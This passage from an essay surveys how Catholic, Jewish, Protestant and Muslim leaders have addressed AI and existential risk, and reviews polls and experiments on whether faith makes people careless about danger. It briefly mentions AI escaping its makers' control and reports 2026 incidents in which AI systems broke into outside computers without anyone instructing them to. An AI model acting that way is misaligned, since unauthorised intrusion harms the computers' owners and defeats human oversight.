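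The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence that Pope Francis approved, devotes one of its 117 paragraphs to existential risk, in a section on war. The Vatican argues that machines that can kill on their own are a small step from machines capable of large-scale destruction, and that some researchers therefore fear for "the survival of entire regions or even of humanity itself". It says this danger demands serious attention. In the next paragraph, it calls such risks theoretical and says the more pressing concern is that malicious people will misuse AI.

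Extinction is therefore marginal to the document. The Vatican also discusses it only as a danger from weapons, leaving out the case that worries many AI researchers most, in which a system built for peaceful work, such as Bostrom's paperclip machine, escapes its makers' control. Ranking misuse first was reasonable in January 2025, but it is less obviously right after the incidents of 2026, when AI systems broke into outside computers without any malicious person telling them to.

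The Vatican touches on loss of control in its section on God. It says that people are handing control of the world's resources to machines, and warns that a society that looks to AI as something greater than itself will become enslaved to its own work. Pope Francis had told G7 leaders in June 2024 that making people depend on the choices of machines would condemn humanity to a future without hope. Both warnings are more about lasting subjection to machines than about extinction.

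The Vatican calls AGI hypothetical and holds that AI can perform tasks but cannot think, and that even an AGI that appeared intelligent would not be thinking. This has little bearing on the danger, though a Catholic might find it reassuring, because a chess program doesn't think in the Vatican's sense either and still beats every human player.

According to the Vatican, technological progress is part of God's plan for creation, but people must direct it towards Christ. Without that condition, the statement could support the view that slowing AI down is impious. The Vatican quotes John Paul II's remark that humanity can turn the world into a garden or a pile of rubble. To keep humanity from destroying itself, it calls for a clear stand against every technology that inherently threatens human life. Like the American bishops on nuclear weapons, it does not claim that God has ruled out such destruction.

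Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis in May 2025, told the cardinals that he chose his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the first industrial revolution and the church now faced another in AI. His first encyclical, a teaching letter to the whole church, is about safeguarding the human person. He signed it on the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's letter on workers, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The summary on the Vatican's *Magnifica Humanitas* page describes the dignity of the human being as "the criterion to orient technical progress", so Leo's main test for a technology is human dignity rather than survival.

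When he presented the letter, Leo asked people to "stay awake" and, as "artisans of hope", to keep building. Jesus gives his disciples the same instruction to stay awake in Mark 13, because they do not know when the master of the house will return. An artisan shows hope by making something, so Leo's phrase is hard to reconcile with the idea that believers should wait for God to deal with AI.

### The questions rabbis prefer

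About two years after ChatGPT appeared, a writer for Rishonim Podcast complained that rabbis write most about the AI questions that matter least. The writer ranks four questions by importance. The least important is whether AI can help people study Torah or keep other commandments, which has been the subject of countless articles. Whether an AI could have a soul gets moderate attention, and job losses get a passing mention. The most important is whether AI might go rogue or otherwise cause a mass catastrophe, which has had "virtually no serious treatment".

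The writer excuses the rabbis on two grounds. First, there is no obvious sign of an emergency, and a rabbi asked whether chicken soup is kosher does not first ask whether the kitchen is on fire. Second, the Torah contains a great deal about study but nothing obvious about technology that makes a society collapse.

The first excuse has weakened, because newspapers have since carried alarms about AI for months. The second was never very strong, because the rabbis' rules about rubble, unfenced wells and raids on border towns deal with uncertain danger whatever its cause. The tradition even has a story about an artificial creature that threatens the world. The essay mentions Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi, who considered around 1700 whether a golem, a humanoid made by magic, could count among the ten men needed for public prayer. His son, Jacob Emden, recorded a legend about their ancestor Elijah of Chelm,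 who made a golem, saw it growing and feared that it would destroy the world. Rather than leave the danger to providence, Elijah pulled the divine name from its forehead. The golem scratched his face before it fell to dust.

The essay praises three people for thinking seriously about AI: David Zvi Kalman, who wrote his doctorate on how Jewish law responded to new ways of keeping time; Moshe Koppel, an AI researcher at Bar-Ilan University; and Rabbi Jonathan Ziring, who lectures on Jewish law in a connected world. Serious thought about AI is not always about extinction, however. In Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next*, from the summer of 2026, Kalman argues against letting AI write sermons because people want at least one part of their lives to be free of machines.

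The same article suggests another reason for the silence. Sara Wolkenfeld, who is in charge of learning at Sefaria, says it is not clear whose job it is in the Jewish world to think about AI. Zvika Krieger, a rabbi in Berkeley who consults for both Anthropic and OpenAI, says that most Jewish leaders don't know much about the subject and that he is often the only person in the room who has worked at a technology company. Krieger compares AI to the printing press and wants Jews to face questions about job losses and how to live a meaningful life, but he does not mention human survival.

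Other rabbis hold that the outcome depends on people but do not say how bad it could be. *Hasidic approaches to AI* (Pardes Institute of Jewish Studies, 2025) compares AI to what Hasidic thinkers call *kelipat nogah*, a husk that is neither good nor bad until people use it. On this view, AI could become destructive or constructive, and its spiritual destiny is "entrusted in human hands". Someone who accepts this comparison cannot assume that God's governance of history guarantees that AI will turn out well.

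### A fast over AI

Haredi leaders have taken the most drastic steps. According to Sapir, 25 prominent rabbis banned chatbots in June 2023, saying that chatbots produce heresy and abomination. The Forward's *There is no Hasidic ban on tech* reports that the rabbis of Skver, a small Hasidic sect, warned of a danger whose severity "is not yet clear and obvious to everyone". An AI safety researcher might say the same, but the rabbis went on to compare AI with the unfiltered internet.

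In January 2026 heads of yeshivas, Hasidic leaders and rabbinical judges met in Lakewood, New Jersey, and agreed to hold a day of prayer and fasting. The Yeshiva World's *LAKEWOOD* describes the threat as an "existential spiritual danger", where "existential" refers to the soul and to a way of life. The rabbis were worried about addiction, emotionally deceptive "relationships" with chatbots, and breaches of Jewish law, above all among children and teenagers. Israel National News' *Rabbis in Lakewood warn of AI addiction* reports that they had discovered people could reach AI services by dialling a number on a phone with no internet connection. A committee of rabbis in Israel blocks such numbers, but the United States has no equivalent. None of the fears in these reports is about extinction.

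On the proposed fast day, people who could fast all day and still do their work were to do so, and the rest were to fast for half the day. Schools were to spend the day warning pupils about AI and promoting phones that cannot access it. The Forward noted that this would add a seventh communal fast to the traditional six, and reported that the rabbis had not yet announced a date. The plan resembles the fasts in Maimonides' code, where the elders use the morning to correct the town's conduct. People who consider prayer and fasting powerful responses to danger also wanted to block the phone numbers.

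The leaders of Gur, one of the largest Hasidic groups, issued their own ban in February 2026. They called AI "the evil inclination of our generation" and forbade followers to converse with it even for work, according to Israel National News. The Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il reports that the ban also covers automated customer service, and that the rabbis mocked people who had found a new friend in a soulless statue. They still allowed tools that do not converse freely, such as image generators. At the end of their letter, the rabbis hope that God will grant long life, peace of mind and an honest living because of these restrictions.

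In late May Aaron Teitelbaum, who leads one of the two branches of the Satmar Hasidim, said that people who use AI are "descending directly into hell" (Tikvah, 2026). Byron (2026) observes in *The Jewish Case Against AI* that Haredi rabbis and the secular left agree that AI threatens the whole social fabric.

Haredi rabbis have a theological reason to fear chatbots more than extinction. An early rabbinic commentary on Deuteronomy teaches that leading someone into sin is worse than killing him, because a murderer removes him only from this world, not the next. Jesus similarly tells his disciples not to fear those who kill the body but cannot kill the soul. But when the rabbis in tractate Yoma debated why saving a life overrides the Sabbath, one said that people should break one Sabbath for a man so that he can keep many more. Extinction would end Sabbath observance, so leaders who care above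 all about the commandments also have a strong reason to prevent it.

### Protestants and Muslims

Protestant statements vary widely, partly because nobody can speak for all Protestants. In 2019 the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention published a statement of principles on AI, which dozens of evangelical leaders signed. The signatories expected AI to far surpass many human abilities, but wrote that they did not fear the future because "nothing we create will be able to thwart His redemptive plan" or replace humanity as the bearer of God's image.

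This comes close to premise (2), but it is ambiguous. It could mean that people will always be here to bear God's image, which implies that humanity will survive. It could also mean that no machine can bear that image, which would still be true if machines had killed everyone. The signatories did not use either meaning to excuse inaction. They also held that nobody can hand over moral responsibility in war to a machine. In 2023 the Convention asked leaders in government, industry and the church to develop and regulate AI with great care.

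The World Council of Churches, which brings together most Orthodox and many Protestant churches, called on governments in June 2023 to regulate AI quickly. In May 2025 Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, two evangelical pastors on good terms with President Trump, wrote him an open letter. They wanted the United States to develop AI tools that cure diseases, but not autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control. That October the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who had advised Pope Francis on AI, signed the call.

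Moore and Rodriguez presumably believe as firmly as the 2019 signatories that God's plan will succeed. But like Wells, the writer for CARE, they do not treat that belief as a reason to let companies build whatever they like.

Muslim institutions have concentrated on ethics and issuing fatwas. In January 2023 the Mauritanian jurist Abdallah bin Bayyah joined Jewish and Catholic leaders in signing the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of principles such as transparency and responsibility that the Vatican had launched with technology companies three years earlier. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, which represents jurists from many Muslim countries, discussed Islamic rulings on AI and its ethics at its session in Doha in 2025. In August 2025 Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, the state body that issues fatwas, held an international conference on training muftis in the age of AI.

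Jurists have good reason to discuss whether a chatbot may answer religious questions, because Muslims already ask chatbots about religion. Rishonim Podcast found rabbis choosing much the same subject. But a Muslim who wonders whether it is lawful to build a machine that might kill everyone will find more help in older sources, such as the Mecelle's maxims on harm.

### Faith leaders and the companies

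In April 2026 religious leaders met representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI at the first gathering of the Faith-AI Covenant, an initiative based on the idea that religious communities have something to teach AI companies. Anthropic held its own two-day summit for Christian leaders in March and another several weeks later for members of other traditions, including Jews, Muslims, Hindus, Sikhs and Taoists.

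Rabbi Joseph Potasnik of the New York Board of Rabbis came closest to discussing catastrophe. He quoted Moses' plea to "choose life" in Deuteronomy and compared AI with the tree of knowledge in Eden, because knowledge without a moral component can be very dangerous. Kalman had promised to keep the details of the April meeting private, but wrote afterwards that he had arrived sceptical and left hopeful. Rabbi Mordechai Lightstone, who runs a Chabad centre for Jews in technology, thinks that people who credit AI with emotions and a soul risk turning a tool into an idol.

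The companies mainly want to know which values their chatbots should have. A rabbi or imam can answer that usefully without addressing whether anyone should build more powerful systems. Alex Pascal of Harvard, who advised President Biden on AI policy, wants religious leaders to raise that second question. He told Jewish Insider that increasingly powerful general-purpose AI "is not inevitable" but a moral choice, and that a very small number of people should not have the power to make it. Jewish Insider also notes that any limits on these systems are left to the companies. An adviser invited by a company, or a rabbi who consults for it, may find it awkward to say that the company should stop.

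### What believers tell pollsters

Pollsters have asked Americans directly about extinction but rarely publish the answers by religion. The polls in the table asked about different kinds of worry, so their percentages are only roughly comparable.

| Poll | Sample | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University, January 2023 | 805 adults | A threat from AI to the existence of the human race | 55% very or somewhat worried |
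| YouGov, April 2023 | About 20,800 adults | AI causing the end of the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | 4,415 adults | Whether AI poses risks to humanity | 61% agreed |
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 5,023 adults | The growing use of AI in daily life | 50% more concerned than excited |

The Reuters poll found that 32 per cent of evangelicals strongly agreed that AI poses risks to humanity, compared with 24 per cent of other Christians. If a strong belief in providence generally made people less worried about large dangers, evangelicals should have been less worried about AI than other Christians, as they are about climate change. The poll also found that 70 per cent of Donald Trump's voters saw a risk to humanity, against 60 per cent of Joe Biden's. Politics may therefore explain part of the difference, as Pew thought it did for climate change.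 AI was also new in 2023, and neither party had a settled view of it.

The Reuters question does not show how many believers fear extinction, because respondents could have taken "risk to humanity" to mean unemployment or disinformation. It also does not compare Christians with people of no religion. In Pew's survey, about 73 per cent said that AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God. All four polls predate the incidents of 2026, which may well have increased worry.

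A better survey would have separate questions on whether God would prevent AI from killing everyone, whether the respondent feels afraid, and whether the government should restrict AI. Someone who answers yes to the first and third questions holds roughly Wells's position. A single question about worry cannot distinguish that person from a fatalist.

### Whether faith makes people careless

In 2015 Daniella Kupor, Kristin Laurin and Jonathan Levav published experiments testing whether thinking about God makes people take more risks. They reminded some participants of God, for instance by having them read a paragraph about him or unscramble sentences containing religious words. In one experiment, participants could earn a small bonus by looking at a bright colour that the researchers said might damage their eyes. Of those who had read about God, 95.5 per cent chose to look, compared with 84.3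 per cent of the others. Seven studies gave similar results, and the effect was stronger among people who thought of God as a reliable protector. In an eighth, people who had taken a risk and lost felt more negative towards God if the researchers had reminded them of him beforehand.

Will Gervais, Stephanie McKee and Sarbani Malik repeated two of the experiments and reported in 2020 that reminders of God did not increase risk-taking in either. The original results may therefore not support the suspicion that faith leads people to neglect danger. Both replications were preregistered: the researchers published their methods and planned analysis before collecting any data, which prevented them from choosing whichever analysis gave a positive result. Other experiments that use religious reminders have also failed to replicate. In 2015 Carlos Gomes and Michael McCullough could not reproduce a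 well-known finding that such reminders make people more generous.

The original eye experiment was also an odd test of courage. Since 84 per cent of the comparison group accepted a danger to their eyesight for a small payment, most of them probably did not believe in the danger.

Even if the original findings were right, they would be weak evidence about AI companies. Kupor and her colleagues also tested online advertisements with and without a mention of God. Mentioning God drew more clicks to an advertisement for skydiving but fewer to one that offered to teach people how to bribe. The researchers claimed only that reminders of God encourage risks that are not immoral. Someone who releases an AI system he cannot control is endangering other people, so the bribery advertisement is the better comparison.

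In 2023, Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright reported eight preregistered experiments with 2,462 participants, in which people who had been thinking about God were more willing to consider recommendations from an AI system instead of a human being. The recommendations ranged from films and food to mutual funds and dental treatment. Their explanation is that thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that human beings are fallible. They found a corresponding pattern in survey data on the use of automated financial advisers by about 53,500 people in 21 countries, although such data cannot show what caused it.

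Because the experiments were preregistered, they deserve more confidence than those of 2015, though they also rely on reminders of God. They do not measure whether people are careless about catastrophe. Someone who lets a program choose a mutual fund may still fear a machine that nobody can switch off. Awareness of human fallibility could also make believers more worried about AI, because humans build it.

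Evidence about people's ordinary behaviour is mixed. A 2013 study of a representative sample of the Dutch population, by Charles Noussair and colleagues, found that church members and frequent churchgoers took fewer financial risks than others. The researchers attributed this more to the social side of belonging to a church than to belief. The finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that religion generally makes people reckless, although avoiding a gamble is different from guarding against a disaster.

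The best-known evidence on the other side concerns tornadoes. In 1972 John Sims and Duane Baumann studied why tornadoes killed more people in the American South than in the Midwest. They asked a few dozen people in Alabama and Illinois to complete unfinished sentences, and found that the Alabamians more often described God as controlling their lives and relied less on weather warnings. They suggested that this fatalism led to more deaths. Later researchers have pointed to other causes, noting that the South has more tornadoes at night and more people in mobile homes, which give almost no protection. A few dozen interviews cannot show how much of the difference in deaths, if any, was due to beliefs about God.

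The general claim that faith makes people careless about risk therefore has little support. More plausibly, some beliefs do so in some situations, as with the few islanders on Montserrat who resisted evacuation.
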